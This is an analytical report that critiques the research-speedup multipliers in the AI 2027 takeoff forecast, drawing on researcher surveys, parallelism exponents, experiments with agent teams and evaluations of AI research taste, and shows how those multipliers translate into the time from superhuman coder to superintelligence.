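The 24 comes from interviews Forethought conducted in March 2024 about a company with 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Each copy would be only as skilled as the person it replaced. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

Kokotajlo and Lifland quote the interview question about the overall pace of progress. In the script, it was followed by a more concrete question about how long the company would take to make the progress it would normally make in 3, 10 and 30 years. Some researchers answered for other periods.

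| Researcher | Normal time → time with the copies | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2; 10 years → 4 or 5; 30 years → 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years → 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3; 10 years → 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years → 1; 10 years → 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

The geometric mean of the answers is about 5, or about 3.7 without the third researcher. The answers also vary with the period considered, but not in a consistent direction. The fourth researcher expected a tenfold speedup over three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth, while the fifth expected the speedup to grow.

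The longer periods fit the multiplier poorly because it compares two research efforts at the same moment with the same compute. A company that makes ten years of progress in two has had only two years of growth in its experiment compute, so answers about long periods may understate the multiplier. The choice of researchers could bias the result upward, because Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and thought their views best represented people who expect relatively fast progress.

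Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the fivefold speedup in overall progress to convert it to a speedup in software progress. They then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for talent and got 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. The exact conversion gives a software speedup of 9 instead of 10, which would make the result about 22. If software accounts for 70% of normal progress, the software speedup is 6.7 and the result is about 17.

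They did not adjust for sleep here, saying that the interviewers had explicitly prompted people to account for it. The published script contains no such prompt, although Forethought mentions working without breaks among the copies' advantages.

### Why the two estimates agree

Both calculations include an intermediate estimate of the speedup at the same imaginary company, where 30 copies of each current employee work 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland get a speedup of 7 × 3 = 21 from the polls, roughly twice the speedup of about 10 they get from the interviews.

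They then multiplied both figures by 2.5 for talent, which leaves the gap unchanged, but applied the diversity penalty only to the figure from the polls. That halves the 21 and closes the gap. The interviews were also about copies of a whole staff, with all its variety, so an estimate based on them needs the same penalty to describe a workforce of near-identical AIs. With the arithmetic corrected, the polls give 29 and the interviews 11 if the penalty is applied to both, or 58 and 22 if it is applied to neither.

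Both estimates use 2.5, so their agreement is not evidence that 2.5 is right. If the true figure were 1.25, the low end of the authors' range, both results would halve and still agree. Even without these problems, two independent estimates with such wide intervals would typically differ by a factor of about two, so a gap of less than 10% would be mostly luck.

The polls and interviews together support a multiplier between 10 and 30, with a midpoint of about 18. The forecast's 25 is toward the top of that range. Since the evidence comes from a handful of people guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, the true figure could easily be outside the range.

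### A guess based on slower companies

Another estimate comes from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, which is mainly Greenblatt's work. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. The normal one has 4,000 employees and a year to work. The slow one has 800 employees, none better than the normal company's median employee, and a week to work. The automated one has 200,000 workers, all as good as the world's best, and 50 years to work.

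Greenblatt thinks the normal company could match the slow company's total progress in at most a tenth of its own time. He argues that going from the normal company to the automated one should help at least as much, and his best guess is a speedup of about 20 times.

His automated workforce is faster and larger than the takeoff forecast's, with factors of 50 for speed and size instead of 30. He also assumes that the company has solved the diversity problem. His 20 should therefore be compared with the 58 and 22 above, which leave out the diversity penalty, and is slightly below the lower figure. Halving it for lost diversity would give 10.

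Like Greenblatt's argument against Newman, the guess assumes that faster labor helps about as much as slower labor hurts. The Slack answers allow a rough check. Researchers working ten times more slowly would have ten times as much compute per hour, so by the group's medians they would progress at 1.18/10 of the normal pace, or 8.5 times more slowly. Researchers working ten times faster would have a tenth as much compute per hour and would progress 10 × 0.6 = 6 times faster. The gain is only somewhat smaller than the loss, which gives Greenblatt some support for changes of about this size.

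He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and are no better at research than a median human researcher. They could ask the same question about speeding up to the human level, and would be wrong to assume that faster labor would hardly help. He concludes that people need specific evidence before assuming that returns start to diminish right at the human level. Some evidence for this exists, but it is thin. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that experiments were already queuing for compute.

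Newer forecasts don't show whether 25 was right, because their speedups are for a different milestone. In its later model, the AI Futures Project dropped the requirement that a superhuman AI researcher be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. The AI now only has to match the productivity of a staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher.

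## Estimating what more AI copies add

The survey-based estimate of 26 for a superhuman AI researcher includes a threefold gain from having 30 times as many researchers. No survey supports that factor, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reached by brainstorming what extra workers could do once a shortage of computing power limits research. Some could watch experiments as they run and stop each one as soon as the next seems more valuable. Others could put more thought into designing experiments and interpreting the results, or work on subjects that need few costly experiments, such as theory. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain at 1.5 to 6 times, with 3 as their central estimate. They expected a larger gain, about 7 times, from making the same researchers 30 times faster.

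Other modelers assume a gain close to 3, but they are guessing too. Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that the gain shrinks as the team grows, so 3 is more likely to be too high than too low for a company that already has 1,000 researchers.

### Why speed should be worth more than numbers

A researcher who works 30 times as fast can do the work of 30 ordinary ones by taking their tasks in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because people can't share out a chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. If a project consists of 30 such steps and each takes a person a day, the fast researcher finishes in a day, while the team of 30 still needs a month. (This ignores the time experiments take to run, which neither can shorten.)

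Work that can be divided still has to be coordinated to avoid duplication. Repeating a discovery adds almost nothing, unlike making a second identical chair. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a case in which four AI agents worked on a software library and shared their notes and finished attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them had built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The first overlap happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. The second happened even though one agent had posted a note claiming the task, because the other would have had to reread that note to learn of the claim.

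Human teams get some compensation for these costs from their variety of ideas, which copies of one AI model mostly lack.

### The exponent behind the threefold gain

Economists usually describe these losses with a single exponent, λ (lambda):

research input = (number of workers)^λ.

Doubling the research input takes twice as many workers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. For 30 times as many workers to triple progress, λ must be log 3 / log 30, or about 0.32. The range given for this progress multiplier, 1.5 to 6, corresponds to a λ between 0.12 and 0.53. The same calculation for speed gives an exponent of 0.57, or 0.60 if the arithmetic error in the estimate of 7 is corrected.

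The table shows the final multiplier for other values of λ, with the forecast's other factors unchanged (7 for speed, 2.5 for talent and 0.5 for lost diversity).

| λ | Gain from 30 times as many copies | Multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 0.32 | 3.0 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 95 |

If extra copies added nothing, the multiplier would fall from 25 to about 9. A lower estimate would require doubting the other factors as well.

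The interviews behind the forecast's other estimate suggest a lower λ. They imply that extra speed and extra copies together would make software progress about nine times faster. If speed alone accounts for a factor of 7, the copies contribute a factor of only about 1.3, and λ is below 0.1. Both gains may instead be too high. If their relative strength stays the same, a factor of 4.1 from speed and 2.2 from copies would also give 9, with a λ of about 0.23.

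The gap between the two exponents also affects how a company should run its AIs, because the same chips can often run fewer copies faster. With exponents of 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for the number of copies, doubling the speed and halving the number of copies would raise the pace of research by about 19%. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine OpenBrain running 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and perhaps a small number at up to 2,000 on specialized chips. How far a company can take this trade depends on how much total output it loses by running each copy faster.

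### What other modelers assume

The meaning of λ varies between publications. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* sets λ at 0.6, nearly twice the 0.32 above, but uses it only to convert the number of researchers into an equivalent speedup. By that measure, 30 times as many researchers are worth as much as the original staff working 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as fast. The model then applies a second exponent of 0.5, because research depends on compute as well as labor. The product of the two exponents, 0.3, is comparable to the 0.32.

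On that basis, the two forecasts' estimates are close. Forethought's model gives a gain of 2.8 from 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from 30 times the speed, compared with 3 and 7 in the takeoff forecast. If we convert numbers to speed instead, 30 times as many researchers are equivalent to a staff 6.8 times as fast in the takeoff forecast.

This agreement is weak support for either figure. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to its 0.6 that it knows of no good evidence for the value, and it lets the combined exponent vary from 0.15 to 0.6. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* saw no justification for the estimate and worried that its formal presentation would make it look better supported than it is. The two forecasts also aren't fully independent, since Lifland reviewed Forethought's paper.

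The researcher Tom Davidson used a higher value, 0.7, in an earlier model of AI takeoff. According to the discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, lowering it to 0.1 lengthened the model's timeline by two to five years, depending on the other settings. That effect is modest, given that the change cuts the gain from having 30 times as many workers from a factor of 11 to a factor of 1.4.

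Economic history might seem a better source than modelers' guesses. The exponent comes from growth models developed by the economist Charles Jones, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for the economy as a whole. It also explains why λ is so hard to estimate. In these models, when growth is steady,

growth in technology = λ × growth in researchers / β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, a λ of 0.75 requires a β of 2.4. But a λ of 0.32 with a β of about 1 fits the same growth rates equally well. Slow progress from a growing research staff could mean that the researchers get in each other's way, or that the remaining problems are harder. The well-known research productivity data collected by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and their co-authors run into the same difficulty. For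 AI research the records are also poor, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* blames flawed data and models for much of the disagreement among experts.

Separating the two effects requires varying the number of researchers while keeping the problem the same. This is fairly easy with AI agents but impossible with historical data from an industry.

### Whether one exponent can cover every team size

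Even if its value is right for today's companies, a constant λ implies that with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as anyone likes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) rejects this with the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. But at any given moment, the existing tools limit how many people can usefully work on the problem.

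Trammell therefore replaces the unlimited exponent with a ceiling. Effective research input is limited by either the number of researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If it lags somewhat, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it lags badly, research may settle at a faster but steady rate of growth. He thinks the ceiling has seldom mattered because researchers were scarcer than ways to use them, but a thirtyfold increase in their number within a few months could make it matter.

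Simple arithmetic also suggests that λ falls as a staff grows. Suppose λ, in Forethought's sense, were 0.4. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would then have the same effect as making the original 100 work 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But the same exponent implies that a company of 1,000 average researchers gets only as much done as one of them working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The first few colleagues must add more than that, so if 0.4 is right for a large company, λ must be higher for a small one. One possible reason, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that a growing workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first. The takeoff forecast needs the λ for going from about 1,000 researchers to 30,000, when those tasks would already be taken.

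One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* raised a similar worry about Greenblatt's estimate of a 20-fold speedup. The commenter suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely. The reply was that even with a harsh λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers increases speed about 5-fold, and that Greenblatt's imagined workers are also 50 times faster. This is a good argument against expecting duplication to cancel most of the speedup. The commenter's 10-fold estimate could still be right, though, since the 5-fold gain in effective labor could easily turn out to be 2-fold.

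### What happens when researchers add agents

In 2026, several groups ran AI agents on research problems and varied how many worked at once. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a Meta system on 30 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models), and they all drew on a shared pool of earlier solutions. The scores are average percentile ranks against the human competitors, with standard errors of about 3.5 points.

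| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Going from one agent to four helped a lot, but going from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. Sharing work mattered as much as the number of agents. After 72 hours, eight agents that started every solution from scratch were barely ahead of a single agent that built on its own earlier work.

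More surprisingly, eight agents working for 3 hours scored slightly higher than one agent working for 24 hours, which uses the same amount of GPU time. According to the formula Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results, a single agent would need about 36 hours to match the eight. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that one fast worker is better than many slow ones.

A likelier explanation is that today's agents make poor use of extra time. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's average score on one machine learning task rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents cooperating for 6 hours scored about 5 points higher. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports similar stalling. Communication between agents did not fix it, although a team whose members periodically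 cleared their memories did better on one task. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, finishes whole research tasks 30 times faster than the best person, so it can't have this weakness to the same degree. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about the value of speed, but better evidence about the effect of using more agents.

The largest test was by Wang and colleagues, who gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU code and formalizing mathematics. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. The statistics of picking a winner explain much of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* attempts exceeds the average by roughly

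σ × √(2 ln *N*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*, so independent copies have no constant λ. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the expected margin by only about half.

On average across the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher than 100 independent agents. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, one team of 100 scored lower than one team of 64. Splitting the 100 agents into ten teams and keeping the best result raised the score by 8% to 30% over the single large team. Team members copied one another quickly, which spreads good ideas through a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The largest teams' lower scores may be partly due to the forum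 the agents used, which listed only the newest and unread posts for teams of that size. There were also only one to five runs of each team size.

Splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best result raised the score by 8% to 30% over the single large team.

How a company organizes its agents therefore affects the gain, as Trammell's argument predicts, but nobody has found an arrangement that works everywhere. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the teams did worse than independent agents on three tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with agents that organized themselves into three teams to improve the training of a small language model. The first improvement they found was one a single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts. On a similar problem, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found no gain from running four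 agents in parallel, though they did 21% better than one agent on a programming contest problem.

None of these experiments yields a λ that could replace the 0.32. A score twice as high doesn't mean twice as much progress, and the tasks came with automatic scoring, which makes it easy to pick the best of many attempts. Most of the agents also had their own computing resources, whereas the forecast's extra copies must share a fixed supply of chips. In *ENPIRE* (2026), for instance, adding agents sharply reduced the time needed to find a good way of training robots, but each new agent got its own robot. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The existing experiments come close to this, but none used more than 100 agents.

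### Whether AI copies work together better than people

Human teams may be a poor guide to λ for AI. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and can exchange code and experiment records. A company also doesn't have to recruit them, and they won't leave to found a competitor. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully when AIs replace humans. Forethought adds that AIs might share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words, and guesses that better coordination could eventually be worth a factor of 3 to 10. If such advantages raised λ from 0.32 to 0.5, the forecast's 26 would become 48.

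In the opposite case, copies make identical mistakes. Trammell calls the lack of variety among today's AIs a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In a small example from *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into one that slightly outscored the developer's own finished version. But they settled early on one recipe, and they inspected the format of their training data but rarely checked its correctness. More agents with the same habit would probably have missed the same errors. Trammell expects developers to overcome the lack of variety eventually, because they can alter an AI model far more easily than a human brain.

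The experiments with copies of one model already include the loss from shared blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland count that loss separately, by halving their estimate to account for lost diversity. A measured gain from 30 times as many copies should therefore be compared with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a λ of only 0.12. Replacing the 3 with such a measurement while keeping the diversity penalty would count the same loss twice.

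## Judging the multipliers above the best human researchers

The forecast's two highest multipliers, 250 and 2,000, include no further gains from speed or extra copies. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is as fast and as numerous as the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) below it, so the whole rise from 25 to 250 has to come from better research. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the size of that rise from a survey of eight people, then extended it to get 2,000.

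The multiplier of 250 is right only if AI's research taste can be about 10 times better than the best human's, and the multiplier of 2,000 requires about 80 times better. The survey was about differences between people, so it can't show whether either is possible. Evaluations in 2026 put the best AI models slightly above human experts at designing experiments, but mostly below people at choosing what to work on.

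### From eight answers to 250 and 2,000

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as the company's best employee and one where everyone is as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times before seeing the answers. For research taste alone, excluding engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times.

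They used the 3.25 for the higher milestones because engineering would no longer be what limits research. An SIAR is two steps of 3.25 above the best researcher:

3.25² ≈ 10.6.

Rounding this to 10 and multiplying by 25 gives 250.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform whole professions, whose median members are less skilled than those at a leading company. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast puts this at a little less than another jump like the one from SAR to SIAR, which is a guess, and adds half a jump for mastering every other cognitive task, for a total of 1.25 jumps. That would raise the multiplier by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, but the forecast lowers the factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, without a calculation. This raises the multiplier from 250 to 2,000.

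A rough check on the 8 comes from another of their guesses, that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. An ASI's lead is twice as long on a logarithmic scale, so switching from the company's median to the world's would multiply the required taste by between 3² = 9 and 10² = 100. The 8 is therefore cautious by their own standards.

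The 3.25 matters more because its effect compounds. The table shows the multipliers for other values, starting from 25 each time. In the table, the step to ASI counts as 0.9 of a jump, which corresponds to the factor of 8.

| Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Multiplier for an SIAR | Multiplier for ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 350 |
| 2.5 | 160 | 810 |
| 3.25 | 260 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 400 | 4,900 |

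If the eight friends had typically answered 2, the forecast for ASI would have been about a sixth as high.

### Whether the pattern continues above the best human

Eight friends of the authors are a small and unrepresentative sample, and none of them has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best. Hindsight may also have inflated their answers, because a researcher whose last few experiments succeeded seems to have excellent taste even though some of that success was luck. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers, which suggests that companies see large differences in ability, although they may also be paying for knowledge of a rival's methods.

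To extend the survey upward, the forecast assumes that research skill follows a lognormal distribution, so each additional standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a researcher's work by the same amount. But a single ratio between the median and the best can't establish the shape of the distribution, even among human researchers. The forecast acknowledges that the assumption probably fails in the lower half, since companies don't hire below a certain level.

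An AI could qualify as an SIAR and still speed up research by less than 250 times. The definition of an SIAR measures the value of the AI's labor without the effect of a shortage of computing power, while the multiplier includes that effect. If the definition measured skill simply by how much faster research goes, an SIAR would have to be 10.6 times better than an SAR, and the only question would be whether anyone could build one.

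Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that the population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best researcher. Their lognormal assumption implies somewhat less. Suppose the world has 100,000 AI researchers and the best has 10 to 32 times the taste of the median, in line with their guesses. The best researcher on a million Earths would then have about 4 to 7 times the taste of ours, and the best on a thousand Earths 2 or 3 times. An SIAR would probably have to be better than any of them.

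### How much room there is at the top

The authors believe that experiment selection alone could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans. They see no sharp drop in the benefit of extra skill near the top of the human range, and no reason to think people are close to the limits of intelligence. *AI 2027* has the multiplier reaching a million by 2035, although the authors put little effort into that number and say the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. The forecast needs far less than a 1,000-fold improvement, so showing that the limit was 100-fold would refute the authors' general claim but neither of the multipliers.

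*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect some room for improvement over the best human researchers. People develop intuition about experiments slowly, from their own experience, whereas a language model can learn from a very large number of papers and may notice patterns that people miss.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the height of the ceiling by analogy with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. They suggest that the best possible human researcher might similarly be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary peers, but they call this highly speculative.

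The argument supports the 250 more than the 2,000. In a common mathematical version of the rule, the chance that the unknown part is more than *k* times as long as the known part is 1/(1 + *k*). If the known part is the gap between the median and best researchers at a company, the chance of tenfold headroom is about a third and that of 80-fold headroom about a fifth. If the known part starts at the world's median AI researcher instead, it is longer, and the chances rise to 50–60% and 34–44%.

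These odds also depend on measuring skill on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the best researcher is 2.25 units above a median of 1, and a ceiling another 2.25 units up would be only 1.7 times the best researcher's level.

The authors apply the rule only to human minds, and they expect a further gap between the best possible human and the best possible AI. An AI can have a larger "brain", a different architecture or a better way of learning. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling, but the authors have no way to estimate how much higher. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

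### Noisy experiments and a limited choice

Research taste may have a low ceiling even for a perfect mind, because some results are unpredictable. Second Thoughts argues that researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell which will work without training a model. This can't be entirely true, because the same essay acknowledges that some researchers are better at picking experiments that succeed, which requires some ability to judge ideas in advance. The weaker claim that chance limits how good anyone's predictions can get is harder to dismiss.

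Another possible limit is the supply of good experiments. Suppose their values follow a lognormal distribution, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The best of 1,000 experiments is then worth about 15 times the average, and the best of a million about 75 times. Perfect taste could not beat random choice by more than that, and the best researchers already choose much better than random. If two thirds are instead within a factor of 7.4, the best of 1,000 is worth about 80 times the average. The potential gain from better taste therefore depends heavily on how much experiments vary in value, which nobody has measured at a leading company.

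An AI with excellent taste might also think of experiments that aren't on anyone's list, so modeling research as a fixed list is too pessimistic. But the forecast doesn't explain how the supply of new ideas changes as AI improves. In early 2024, Lifland built a model with an explicit pool of experiments, each with its own value and implementation time. He and Kokotajlo thought the approach was promising but didn't have time to develop it for the forecast.

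### Measuring the research taste of AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland had no direct measurement of AI's research taste when they made the forecast. The most relevant one now available is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight AI research tasks from P-Zero Research. The tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. To separate taste from programming ability, *TasteVal* has the tested model only design experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip for training AI models.

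Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts were paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then given the same coding assistant and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The takeoff forecast treats taste in a similar way, describing an SIAR as needing about a tenth of the best human's experimental resources for the same progress.

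The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Opus 5.5 cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert.

These results make it much more plausible that AI will pass the best human researchers, but they don't show how far past them it can go. If the baseline were equivalent to the median researcher at a leading company, an SAR would need a multiplier of 3.25 and an SIAR about 34. Getting from 2.3 to 34 takes almost four more doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than the compute multiplier, with no sign of acceleration.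 New models reach the expert's score much sooner than old ones did, but the gains in how far they surpass it are much smaller.

Results on these tasks are also easier to judge than those of most research at an AI company. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, which then had to devise their own measures of progress. The models' compute multipliers fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse too.

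Success on the tasks also didn't require original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the human submissions. The evaluation therefore can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing methods. A model can beat the experts by combining and adjusting known methods, but that kind of improvement may run out before a model's taste is 10 times better than the best human's.

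When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute but cost 53% more to run. The interval for the efficiency multiplier, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

They also tested how much chance limits prediction, by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. They reran some experiments and estimated that unavoidable noise accounts for at least 0.21 of this error. The best models' error was about halfway between those two numbers, so even a perfect forecaster could only cut it by about half. Chance therefore limits prediction, but it doesn't make results unpredictable. This estimate comes from tasks chosen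 partly for their low noise, and larger experiments could be more or less predictable.

### Choosing what to work on

*TasteVal* gives every participant a problem to solve, but research taste also includes deciding which problems are worth solving. Models have done worse at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss.

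In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments on language processing, and a separate AI tried to run them all. The models' first choices matched the AI judges' top choice more often than random picks did. But the study did not show that they were better than taking the first experiment the model had written down.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research using only the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches.

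Agreement with people is a poor test of superhuman taste, though. An AI with better judgment than the researchers in *TASTE* or *IdeaTaste* would lose points for disagreeing with them. Low scores on these tests show that models don't yet choose as people do, but they are weaker evidence that models choose badly.

### What the forecasters believe now

P-Zero Research's preliminary results had already influenced the forecasters by August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised his median estimate of the ratio between the best and median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves by about a tenth. The results also influenced Brendan Halstead's estimates, and he put the ratio at 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his at 4. In the original formula, a ratio of 4 would raise the multiplier of 250 to 400. *TasteVal*'s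 main results are better evidence about the speed of improvement than about this ratio, because they compare models with the best human attempt, not the best human with the median human.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own, faster trend into the forecasters' newer model and left Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged. The median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This result assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

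In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that fit new evidence about the pace of AI progress. In the median run, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median researcher. On the original forecast's scale, a median researcher is one step of 3.25 below an SAR and three such steps below an SIAR.

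## Turning multipliers into calendar time

Converting a research speedup multiplier into a date also requires an estimate of how much work remains. The takeoff forecast measures that work in human-only years, the time researchers without AI help would need on fixed hardware. Its median estimates add up to 118 human-only years between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence, which the multipliers compress into less than one calendar year.

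The evidence so far supports somewhat lower multipliers, which would lengthen takeoff from about 10 months to about 15. The estimates of how many years the research would take humans alone have a larger effect on takeoff length. Doubling one guess behind those estimates, a change well within its stated uncertainty, makes takeoff last more than two years.

### From 118 years to ten months

The work between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take humans alone 4 years, or 0.8 years if AI made research 5 times faster throughout. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over this period because the AI keeps improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland have it rise exponentially, so halfway through the work it is about 11, the geometric mean of 5 and 25, instead of the 15 that a linear rise would give.

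Each small piece of the work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces gives

calendar time = *H* / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁) × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂),

where *H* is the number of human-only years, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the multipliers at the two milestones, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the first stretch this is 4/1.61 × (0.2 − 0.04), or 0.40 years.

| Stretch | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average speedup | Calendar years |
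|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 |
| SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 |
| Total | 118 | | 138 | 0.86 |

The first stretch contains about 3% of the work but takes almost half of the time.

The forecast's own simulation has medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first is a little lower than in the table because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. The median for the whole takeoff is about 13 months rather than 10 because the distributions have long upper tails, so their medians don't simply add up.

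The forecast gives an 80% range of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts the upper end of the human-only range, 380 years, to about 6 calendar years, and the forecast's date range for the SIAR ends in 2034.

### Changing the multipliers

The next table shows how long takeoff would last with other multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish these alternatives. The figures come from changing only the multipliers in the formula and keeping the human-only years the same.

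| Multipliers | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|
| Original: 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 | 0.86 |
| SIAR at 100 instead of 250 | 1.1 |
| ASI at 250 instead of 2,000 | 1.1 |
| SC at 2 instead of 5 | 1.2 |
| SAR at 10 instead of 25 | 1.3 |
| Moderately lower: 3, 18, 180 and 1,440 | 1.3 |
| All four halved | 1.7 |
| All four low: 2.6, 10, 40 and 140 | 3.2 |
| No increase after the SAR's 25 | 5.0 |
| No increase after the SC's 5 | 23.6 |

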